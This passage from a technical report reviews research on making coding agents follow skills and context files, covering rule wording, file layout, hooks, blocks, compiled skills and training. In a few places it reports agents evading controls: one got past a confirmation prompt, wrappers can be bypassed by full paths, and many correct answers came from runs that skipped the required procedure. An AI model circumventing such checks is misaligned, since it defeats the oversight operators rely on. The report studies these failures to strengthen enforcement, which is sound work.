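- When Claude misses a rule, make the rule more prominent or word it more strongly, for example "MUST filter" instead of "always filter".
- Run the task without a skill first, write just enough to fix what goes wrong, and test the skill on every model that will use it.

Google's *Agent Skill best practices* recommends that a skill's description use words that users are likely to type, state its trigger and avoid overlap with other skills. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* recommends planning two or three uses in advance, each with its trigger, steps and result.

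OpenAI puts more weight on the result. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing a good outcome and the constraints that matter, then letting the model choose an efficient route. OpenAI warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise or make answers mechanical. But it also says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, so developers can give specific instructions where a product needs them. The revenue skill needs them because the finance team cares how the agent calculates the total.

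Anthropic's advice on examples has changed with its models. *Prompting best practices* recommends a few varied examples to improve accuracy and consistency. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic reports that with the newest models, examples of how to use a tool narrow the options Claude explores, and he prefers to design the tool so that its use is obvious. An example of a finished commit message may still help, because the author wants the model to copy its form.

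### Four ways to write one rule

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested whether the style of a sentence affects adherence. They took 86 programming tasks from Gloaguen and colleagues' set, covering ten projects, and added one rule as the last line of each project's context file. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the opening line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They worded the rule four ways and ran each version three times per task. A run complied only if every such function had the comment.

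The table gives the four sentences in shortened form and the share of runs that complied. In the shortened sentences, "the comment" stands for the marker and its position. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two models ran in Qwen Code.

| Style | Sentence | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Add the comment to every Python function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
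| Command with a reason | The same, "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Condition | If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Ban | Never add or modify a Python function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Style made a significant difference to every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which hardly ever complied. The other three models did worse with the conditional sentence than with either the direct command or the command with a reason. Sonnet 5 did best with the direct command and gpt-oss-120b with the reason, while Opus 5 did about equally well with either. The gap between the best and worst sentence was 54 points for Sonnet 5, the weaker Claude model, and 14 for Opus 5.

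Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether it applies. But the direct command covers the same functions, so the agent has to identify them either way. Both commands also refer to "every Python function", while the condition and the ban refer to "a Python function". Since one missing comment made the whole run a failure, the word "every" may account for part of the difference in results.

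Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one sentence for each style, so they can't separate the effect of a style from that of its wording. They also tested only one rule, a marker comment that doesn't affect how the code works, so the results may not carry over to a rule about refunds or consent. Their advice to avoid conditional phrasing makes sense for a rule that always applies, but some rules need a condition, such as an instruction that applies only to scanned PDFs.

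Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the wording. No wording got gpt-oss-120b above 21%, while the worst wording for Opus 5 still reached 64%. The two open models ran only in Qwen Code, so the harness may partly explain their low scores.

### Reasons, capitals and bans

Anthropic also advises authors to explain the reason for an instruction, saying this helps Claude generalise. In the test of the marker comment, adding a reason left Opus 5's compliance unchanged, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14. Giving a reason therefore doesn't reliably improve compliance. But the task was a fixed action that needed no interpretation. Anthropic's claim is about cases the author didn't foresee, which none of these studies tested.

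A reason can also give the model a fact it needs, such as that the import program later subtracts refunds, whereas "because accuracy matters" would add no such fact.

Vendors give inconsistent advice on capitals and "must". In its skill guide, Anthropic suggests "MUST filter" as a possible fix. But according to prosperinai's newsletter article *Official Claude Prompting*, Anthropic warned that prompts written to stop older models from neglecting their tools and skills could make Claude Opus 4.5 use them too readily. Anthropic recommended replacing phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". Vercel had a related problem. Its instruction that the agent must invoke a skill led the agent to neglect the project.

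None of the experiments here compared a rule in capitals with the same rule in ordinary type. Every version of a similar marker rule in McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) had "MUST" in capitals, and models still left the marker out of about a third of functions. Capitals may help a neglected rule stand out, but not if every rule is in capitals.

Another common piece of advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. Sonnet 5's results seem to support this for required steps, since compliance was 71.6% with a direct command and 17.3% with a ban that the agent had to add a comment to satisfy. Required steps are therefore better phrased as commands. The result has little bearing on a true prohibition such as "do not email the report", which no positive instruction can replace. For example, "save the file in the project folder" doesn't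 forbid emailing it as well.

When an author wants one method instead of another, it is probably safest to state the wanted method and rule out the other, especially when the rule goes against common practice. For example, the instructions could say "Count refunded orders at full price" and add "do not subtract refunds." This is an inference from how models fail, and nobody has tested the pair of sentences against either one alone.

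### Length, order and number of files

McMillan tested the layout of context files separately from their wording, in 1,650 Claude Code sessions that produced 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rule in the context files required the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without the rule, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so wherever it appeared in the other sessions, the agent was responding to the file.

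The table shows the share of functions that complied in the main comparisons. McMillan kept the other features of the file constant in each row.

| Feature | Versions | Functions that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
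| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. The factors were 0.096 and 0.053, so the data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction.

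The evidence on position and number of files is weaker. Results were 5.9 points worse with the rule on the last line than near the top, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true drop could be close to 12 points. This undermines McMillan's claim to have ruled out effects larger than about 6 points. The 6-point drop with four files is uncertain in the same way.

The results on length don't justify filling a file with advice. McMillan scored only the marker rule, so the longer files might have made the agent neglect other instructions without affecting the score. The experiment also stopped at 500 lines, so it can't show whether Anthropic's recommended limit is right. It didn't test Anthropic's warning about filling the context window either, because even a 500-line file takes up only a small part of a modern one.

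The contradictory rule, a general point of style, told the agent not to put ordinary comments inside functions. The marker rule was specific and gave auditing as its reason, so the agent may have treated the marker as an exception. A rule that explicitly banned `@tracked` might have had more effect. Contradictions can also slow an agent down without changing the outcome. Shihipar reports that Claude usually works out what the user wants from conflicting instructions, but has to think harder to do it.

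Authors often put the most important rule first, although model makers have sometimes advised the opposite. McMillan cites Anthropic's guidance for long prompts, which puts instructions near the end, and Shihipar recalls that earlier Claude models were more likely to follow instructions there. In a skill, the better reason to put a rule first is that the model is more likely to receive the start of the file. An agent may read only the beginning, and compaction can cut off the end of a long file. Anthropic recommends a table of contents for any reference file over 100 lines, so that an agent that reads only part of the file can still see what it contains.

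McMillan found larger differences between tasks than between layouts. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page, but in only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Someone who tests a rule on one easy task may therefore get a misleadingly good result. The two figures don't show that editing existing code is always harder, because each came from a single task and the tasks differed in many ways.

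Each additional function the agent wrote within a session also lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that starts at 70% (odds of 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33) would fall to 57% after ten more functions (odds of 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰, or 1.31).

Compliance varied widely around that average. It did not decline steadily in one of the three longer tasks. In the analytics task, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while it stayed high in other types. In sessions with at least one missing comment, the agent typically first omitted one at the fourth function, but still complied in 55% of the functions after that. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it needs to be tested again in a new experiment. It suggests that anyone writing a rule that covers many items should ask for a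 check of every item at the end, whatever the layout of the file.

### Requirements that the author leaves out

Layout and phrasing matter only for rules that the prompt states. When a prompt omits a requirement, the model has to guess it. The older models that Yang and colleagues tested were best at guessing format requirements, and met 70.7% of them almost every time. They were much worse at guessing requirements that apply only in certain situations. Which month to report and what to do with a region that had no orders are requirements of this second kind, so models guess them poorly when the prompt leaves them out.

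Even a good guess is less dependable than an instruction, because it may change when the model or another part of the prompt changes. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* advises keeping production systems on one exact model version and building tests that measure how the model responds to the prompt. Keeping one version delays changes caused by the model until the next upgrade, when the tests become necessary.

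An explicit default, such as "Report the last complete month unless the request names another", means the model doesn't have to guess when the user doesn't specify, and the user can still choose something else. Anthropic's form, one default with a named exception, does the same. No study in this report directly compares that form with a list of options, so the support for it comes from the evidence about guessing.

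However, models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time, on average, when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. A few requirements conflicted, but accuracy on others fell sharply for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's accuracy on an instruction to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. Current models can probably follow longer lists, but the results on whole checklists suggest that they still miss some items.

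Yang and colleagues therefore had a program search for the best set of requirements to state. It tried different combinations with Llama 3.3 70B and tested every requirement each time, including those left out of the prompt. This raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, although most of the gain came from one of the three tasks. They recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them whenever the prompt or model changes. An author can then delete a line the current model doesn't need and find out whether the next model needs it.

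### When people write complete specifications

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the effect of making people spell out what they want. They gave each of 72 people one of two short programming tasks, either suggesting meeting times or checking whether resources could meet a set of requests. All used the free version of ChatGPT-4o. A third started prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a complete specification, which also covered edge cases, forbidden behaviour, conditions that must always hold, and rules for choosing between valid answers.

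The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. On average, programs failed 21.5 tests without a specification, 19.7 with the light template (8.7% fewer) and 11.4 with the complete specification (47.2% fewer). The largest improvement was in conditions that must always hold, where the failure rate fell from 93% to 31%. Only one of the 24 programs written with the complete specification passed every test.

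The simple comparison between the three groups was highly significant. In a model that adjusted for the task, the complete specification halved the expected number of failures, but this effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Onagh and Nayebi also note that the longer template made people plan more carefully, so the improvement may not come from the text alone. Participants carried only 60% of the complete specification's elements into their prompts. The study tested people working with an older chatbot, and an agent that reads a stored skill may respond differently.

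In a second stage, Onagh and Nayebi added a requirement, such as a ban on meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays, and the participants revised their work. Four people in the complete group broke something that had worked, compared with two in each of the other groups. Eight cases are too few to show a real difference. After the revision, the light group had nearly caught up with the complete group on the researchers' five-point scale of test results. This weakens the case for requiring the longest template every time.

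The researchers warn that explicit requirements need updating along with the prompts, tests and code, because an old requirement may still influence the model. In the revenue skill, for example, the refund rule becomes wrong if the finance team switches to an import program that no longer subtracts refunds. A model that follows the rule will overstate revenue every month, while one without it might have guessed correctly. Each unusual rule should therefore have an owner who knows when it stops being true.

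### Emphasising neglected instructions

An author can also wait for failures and strengthen only the instructions that the agent neglected. Skill Coverage tested this on SkillsBench with five model-harness pairs. After a task failed, a language model compared the log with the skill to find instructions that the agent had broken, possibly causing the failure. Another prompt was then used to rewrite those instructions to make them more prominent, and the agent attempted the task three more times.

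On average, 16.0% of the new attempts on failed tasks succeeded. The rate ranged from 7.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands to 30.7% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at 18.1%. Besides adding emphasis, the edits sometimes turned an instruction into a checklist, fixed the order of steps, or required evidence that the agent had done something.

The researchers did not rerun the failed tasks with the original skills. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on another, so some of these tasks would have passed without the edits. The 16.0% is therefore an upper estimate of the edits' effect. *Skill Coverage* also reports that GPT-5.5 followed 66.2% of the strengthened instructions when they came up again, and that the three models in OpenHands followed about 44%.

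The method is still useful for deciding what to edit. The author can use the log to find which instruction failed, then change that line without making the rest of the file longer or more emphatic. Rerunning the old and new versions the same number of times would show whether the change helped.

### The revenue skill rewritten

The original revenue skill was short and mostly clear, but it left several choices open. It had no default month, and it never said whether the `orders` column should contain the number of orders or the number of items sold. It also gave no reason for its most surprising rule. This version fills those gaps:

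```
---
name: monthly-revenue-report
description: Builds the monthly revenue report from the orders export.
  Use when someone asks how much a month brought in, for monthly
  revenue or sales by region, or for the month-end sales file.
---
Report the last complete month unless the request names another.
```

1. From orders.csv, keep every order dated in that month, including
   every refunded order.
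2. For each region, add up quantity x unit price for every order kept.
   Do not subtract refunds, because the import program subtracts them
   later.
3. Write revenue.csv with the columns month, region, orders, revenue,
   in that order. The import program needs these exact names.
   - Write the month as YYYY-MM.
   - In the orders column, put the number of orders kept.
   - Give every region in orders.csv a row, with zeros if it had no
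     orders that month.
4. Do not email the report to anyone. If the request asks for that,
   save the file and explain that the finance team sends it.
5. Before finishing, check every row of revenue.csv against steps 1-3.
   Correct any error and check again.
```

Some of these changes have experimental support, while others follow custom or are a matter of judgement.

| Change or choice | Basis | Status |
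|---|---|---|
| State a default month | Yang and colleagues found that models guess situational requirements poorly and that guesses change with the model | Evidence, from older models |
| Use direct commands and "every order" | Tsuchida and colleagues got better results from this wording than from a condition | Evidence, from one rule |
| Define the columns and the case of an empty region | Onagh and Nayebi found fewer failures with complete specifications | Evidence, from people using a chatbot |
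| Check every row at the end | McMillan found lapses within sessions, and *Skill Coverage* used similar edits without a control | Weak evidence |
| Explain the refund rule and column names | Reasons had mixed effects on compliance, but these contain facts that the agent lacks | Judgement |
| Say what to do if the user asks for an email | This settles a likely conflict, though models often favour the user | Judgement |
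| Add likely user phrases to the description | Google and Anthropic recommend it, but the measured effect of good descriptions was small and came from keyword search | Mostly custom |
| Put the default first | McMillan found no clear effect of position, but the start of a file is more likely to survive | Mostly custom |
| Avoid capitals and keep the email ban as a ban | No experiment here tested either choice | Custom |

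The new version is longer, and the model could miss any of the added lines. The author should run both versions several times with each model the team uses, on the same export, which should include a month with refunds and a region without orders. If every model already writes the month as YYYY-MM, that line can go, as long as the format is still tested. The refund rule should stay even if a model gets it right without help, because the rule contradicts the usual meaning of revenue.

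## Enforcing a procedure in code and training models to follow it

However well a skill is worded, the model still has to carry out every line. The skill's author can move some or all of those lines into ordinary code, and the model's developer can train the model to follow written procedures more closely.

### From one script to a whole program

Code can take over a single calculation or the entire procedure. The table shows four degrees of control, using the revenue skill.

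| Form | What the code controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled script | How one step works, if the model runs the script | A script adds up the orders, refunded ones included |
| Hook | What happens at a fixed moment | A program checks the column names whenever the agent finishes a turn |
| Block | Whether a forbidden action goes through | The harness rejects any call to the email tool |
| Whole program | Which steps run, and in what order | A program does everything and asks the model only which month the user means |

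Anthropic recommends using hooks for actions that must always happen, rather than relying on the model to choose them. According to Anthropic's reference page, Claude Code can run hooks at the start or end of a session, once per turn, or around each tool call. A hook around a tool call can run after the model has written the call but before the harness carries it out, so it can stop an email before it is sent.

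Blocking an agent's actions works better for enforcing prohibitions than for enforcing required steps. Before a run ends, a program often can't determine whether the agent has skipped a step or just hasn't reached it, so the rule-checking system in *AgentLTL* checks rules about required steps only after the run.

Scripts save the model from writing the same code in every session. *AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026) describes the Agent Instruction Protocol, a format that represents a skill as a graph of steps with stated inputs and outputs. Scripts handle the mechanical steps, and text describes those that need judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 converted the skills for 27 SkillsBench tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each task five times with each version. Sonnet's pass rate rose from 53% with the original skills to 67% with the converted ones.

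The protocol doesn't enforce anything yet. The agent still reads the graph and decides what to do, and Blumenfeld and Webber leave enforcement to future work. Opus also wrote working code that many of the original skills lacked, so the gain may come from that code rather than the graph.

A faulty script fails the same way each time. One converted skill for filling in job-offer letters looked for a field named `RELOCATION`, but the template's field was named `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`, so all five attempts failed. The repeated error was easy to trace, and all five attempts passed after the conversion instructions were corrected.

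### Checks built from a context file

Writing a check by hand for every rule takes time. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, had language models write the checks from a project's context file. The system first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing", for example, becomes a rule about backend tests only. It then produces one of three kinds of check:

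- For rules about commands, a small wrapper intercepts the command before it runs.
- For rules about code style, a program searches the structure of the code for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about how parts of a project may depend on one another, a program examines the files and their links. Where such a rule needs judgement, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, if a file says "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), ContextCov blocks the alternatives npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the file's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise, but may not notice a missed violation.

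ContextCov generated 788 checks for 12 Python projects, and these flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human reviewers examined 384 of the flagged cases and judged 82.8% to be real violations. This sample doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. The context files were also easier than most real ones, because a model had written them from the projects' documentation and settings and was instructed to include only explicit rules.

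GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 repair tasks in the OpenCode harness. With the context file alone, 67.0% of its final patches passed every check. With up to five rounds of feedback from ContextCov, 88.3% did. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the patches and gave feedback in words, 50.3% passed.

The comparison is biased towards ContextCov, because its checks both guided the agent and graded the result. When Sharma had the Opus reviewer grade all the final patches, it found no fault in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the context file alone. Sharma attributes this to the reviewer objecting to different things. The 50.3% figure is also doubtful, because the paper reports identical results for the reviewed patches under both graders (151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations), which looks like a copying error.

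On the benchmark's own tests, which are a more independent measure, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% without it, so the strict checks did not hinder the repairs. Some of that gain may come from the extra rounds, although the agent had the same number of rounds with the Opus reviewer and solved only 52.3%.

ContextCov is meant to catch agents' mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get around its checks. Its wrappers work only when the agent calls a program by its short name, so an agent can bypass them by typing the program's full path. The laboratory agent that installed 107 skills also got past a confirmation prompt, so an important rule needs a stronger block than these.

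### How models respond to a block

*AgentLTL* tested seven models on procedures of 2 to 50 steps using simple arithmetic tools. In one setting, a program blocked any call that broke a rule and returned the reason, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Adherence rose for five models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 60% to 87%. It fell slightly for Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, which had done best without blocking.

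A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Under this setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's adherence dropped to 53% and Kimi-K2.6's fell from 83% to 72%, probably because ending a run early leaves the remaining steps undone. According to the paper, stopping partway can itself cause harm in real work, such as when an agent has completed only half of a transaction.

### Releasing one step at a time

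A harness can also control the order of a procedure by withholding later steps until the agent has reported on the current one. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compares this with putting the whole procedure in the system prompt, across 15,475 trials with four open models. The trials used written business procedures from 13 fields, such as classifying dangerous goods.

The table gives the share of trials in which the agent used at least half of the tools the procedure called for, and the change, in percentage points, in the share of trials with a correct answer. Both exclude one field in which the team couldn't measure tool use reliably.

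| Model | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 |

Requiring only half of the tools is lenient. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse with single steps than with the whole procedure. Schabert and Peters consider the stricter measure unreliable because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs.

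In checks on business customers, the method revealed that 31–49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. Giving the models one step at a time cut this to 0–8%. It also led to a few more wrong answers and cost two to three times as much, but a company that must prove it made those checks would probably accept that.

Procedures with many branches suffered most, because the model couldn't look ahead. In video classification, accuracy backed by tool use fell by 22 points. In customer service, an early version of the procedure had the agent consider escalating a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Agents that saw the whole text could partly make up for this ordering, but agents that saw one step at a time could not.

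### SIGIL

SIGIL, the system by Dantanarayana and colleagues, turns an entire skill into a program. It works in four stages:

1. A capable model reads the skill and lists its requirements. For each one, it records the source text, any conditions, and whether the action is required, optional or forbidden. A model then compares the list with the skill and sends back anything missing.
2. The model arranges the requirements into a graph of basic operations, called an intermediate representation. Some operations ask a model for a judgement, some call a tool, and others set the order.
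3. SIGIL checks that the graph covers every listed requirement, that each operation will have the information it needs, and that the tools exist. It repairs simple faults itself and returns the rest to the model. If faults remain after a set number of attempts, compilation fails.
4. Fixed rules translate the graph into a program in a language called Jac, without any further help from a model.

For the health-data skill's check on privacy agreements, the central part of the graph, in simplified form, is:

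```
status = SELECT(input; health data, not health data)
if status is health data:
    agreement = OBSERVE(registry of agreements)
    if agreement is valid:  ACT(send to outside company)
    otherwise:              RETURN(blocked)
```

The model answers only the first line. The program looks up the agreement, and on this path it can't send anything until the lookup succeeds.

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills for work such as privacy compliance, security audits and clinical reports. Each skill had three tasks, and four models attempted each task three times. When the models read the original skills, they met 26–54% of the requirements on average. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four scored 100%. With programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they scored 96–100%.

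The four models were Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so even Opus 5 met at most 54% of the requirements when it worked from the text. But it ran in a basic agent loop and might have done better in a full harness such as Claude Code.

SIGIL also cut total token use by 21–45% for three of the models, because each call contained only the text needed for one step. Llama used 2.13 times as many tokens with SIGIL as without it, mainly because it had previously stopped before finishing. These figures leave out the tokens used to compile the skill, and a team that runs the skill once a month might take a long time to save that many.

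For comparison, the team tried two ways of improving the text for GPT-4o. GEPA, which rewrites instructions using feedback from earlier runs, raised adherence from 32.6% to 37.2%. With SkVM, which adapts a skill to the model and harness, adherence was 31.7%. These results suggest that wording alone isn't enough, but GPT-4o is an old model. Wording made a large difference to Claude Sonnet 5 in the marker-comment test, so better text might help current models more.

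SIGIL raised task success too. On SkillsBench, the average share of checks passed rose by 20.8 points for Opus 5, 35.7 for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama and 3.5 for GLM-5.2.

### How much of SIGIL's result follows from its design

A program runs the steps it contains, so adherence was almost certain to rise sharply if the compiler interpreted the skill correctly. The perfect scores are more surprising. Opus 5 built 83.7% of the requirements into the structure of its programs and left the rest as written instructions to the model. Some of the 83.7% guaranteed only that the program would prompt the model, not that the model would answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B met 26% of the requirements when it read the skills, yet it apparently met all of them with the programs, including those that still depended on the model.

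Short, focused questions may be much easier for a small model. The marking may also have been too generous. GPT-5 judged every requirement and could inspect the compiled program as well as the log, although it was told not to give credit automatically for the program's structure. Experts reviewed the list of requirements, but the paper describes no human check of GPT-5's verdicts. SIGIL very probably improves adherence greatly, but the 100% figure is best read as an upper estimate.

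The main danger is that the compiler misreads the skill. SIGIL relies on a model's judgement to check the program against the skill, so a plausible mistake can survive. If the compiler misread the revenue skill's refund rule, the program would report the wrong total every month, whichever model ran it. A model that read the skill itself each time might make that mistake only some of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol dropped 2.5% of the requirements when compiling skills into programs, while the other two models kept them all. Dantanarayana and colleagues compiled each skill only once with each model, so we don't know how much the programs vary between attempts. They also didn't count steps that a model added without any basis in the skill.

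A program has the advantage that someone can review it before anyone uses it. SIGIL links each requirement to its source text, so the finance team could trace the refund rule from the skill to the code. After one careful review, the team would not need to check the code again until the skill changed.

### Training models to use skills

Training can improve how a model uses a skill without adding code around the model. In *SKT*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 4,000 tasks from 2,000 public skills and had four stronger models attempt them. They kept only runs that earned full marks and passed a model's review, which checked that the agent had read each skill before taking the actions it should guide and had applied it correctly. They used the remaining 27,164 runs to train two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B.

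Scores rose in all 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by 3.2 to 18.9 points. In OpenCode, Qwen's score rose from 55.2 to 72.5 on 100 new tasks whose skills had not appeared in training. The same process generated both these tasks and the training tasks, so they were probably similar. On SkillsBench, which other people wrote, Qwen's score rose from 5.8 to 15.8, which is a large relative gain but still a low score.

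The trained model had learned to use skills and not just to do similar tasks. Training added 8.7 to 18.9 points on these two benchmarks when the model had access to the skills, but at most 5.7 points when it didn't. About half of the gain carried over when Tan and colleagues trained the model in one harness and tested it in another. Training on a mixture of runs from both harnesses recovered most of the rest.

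The quality of the examples mattered a great deal, since Qwen's scores fell on all four benchmarks when the team skipped its checks and trained on raw generated runs. The scores measure results, so they don't show how many of a skill's steps the trained models followed.

### Training on the procedure itself

*AgentLTL* provides more direct evidence on adherence. It describes the training of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short procedures with the reward

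R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25e^(−d)

C is the weighted share of the procedure's rules that the run satisfied, A is the score for the answer, and d is the distance between the agent's tool calls and those of a correct run. A run that follows every rule and makes the right calls but gives a wrong answer in the right format has C = 1, d = 0 and A = 0.1, so it earns 0.775. A run that gets the correct answer without following the procedure correctly earns less than the maximum.

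| Test | Adherence before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures with new values | 56% → 85% | 5% → 68% |
| Two kinds of procedure left out of training | 63% → 80% | 8% → 46% |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 65% → 77% | 23% → 62% |
| Full benchmark of longer procedures | 56% → 78% | 13% → 57% |

The model improved on unfamiliar procedures and tool names, so it had evidently learned more than a fixed sequence of calls. It still got no correct answers on procedures that combined nested loops with branches.

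All the tools did arithmetic and the procedure produced the answer, so following the rules and getting the right result went together. *RLVP* also found that rewarding rule-following helped in this situation. The gains may not carry over to much larger models, or to rules that an agent can break and still reach the desired outcome, such as a rule about a patient's consent.

Developers of coding models have run into the same problem. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, tends to make the model forget rules in the system message. Over half of the agent tasks earned no reward because the model broke such a rule. In response, the developers added invented rules to coding tasks and trained the model on runs meant to solve the task while following the rules.

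Other training for skills still rewards only the result. In *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026), a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward for choosing the expected skill, because the researchers wanted it to be able to find other useful ones. That makes sense if skills are optional aids, but it doesn't reward the model for following a skill that a company requires.

### Judgement, upkeep and exceptions

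Code can enforce a check only after something has decided that the check applies. If the model in the health-data example labels a patient's record as "not health data", the program never looks up the agreement. Claude Code can use a model inside a hook to make such decisions, but that model can also be wrong. Training might improve this judgement, though these studies don't measure it separately. A program also can't check whether a model has followed some kinds of instructions.

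A procedure gets harder to maintain as more of it moves out of the text. ContextCov regenerates only the checks whose rules have changed. A team that uses SIGIL must recompile a skill after editing it and should review the compiled program again. Neither system can detect that a rule has become wrong if its text hasn't changed.

A procedure trained into a model is even harder to update. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) trains models on runs guided by a skill so that they no longer need its text. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-4B reached 82.5% success with this method, compared with 54.7% after training on runs made without the skill. This could save tokens when the technique is stable. But a finance team can't edit a line to correct a refund rule trained into a model, so private rules that may change belong in a file.

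Cherny expects better models to make such structure unnecessary. SIGIL's results don't yet support this, since Opus 5 gained more than 45 points in adherence. If a company changes a procedure every month, compiling and reviewing it may still take more work than the extra adherence is worth.

Legitimate exceptions are the hardest case for code. If the orders export switched to cents, a compiled revenue program would report totals a hundred times too high unless its author had foreseen the problem, whereas a model reading the skill might notice the change. The author can reduce the risk by having the program stop and alert a person when a total is more than, say, ten times the previous month's. Training could perhaps teach models to recognise such cases, but Tan and colleagues kept only runs that applied every skill successfully, so their models had no examples of an agent rightly refusing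 to follow a skill.
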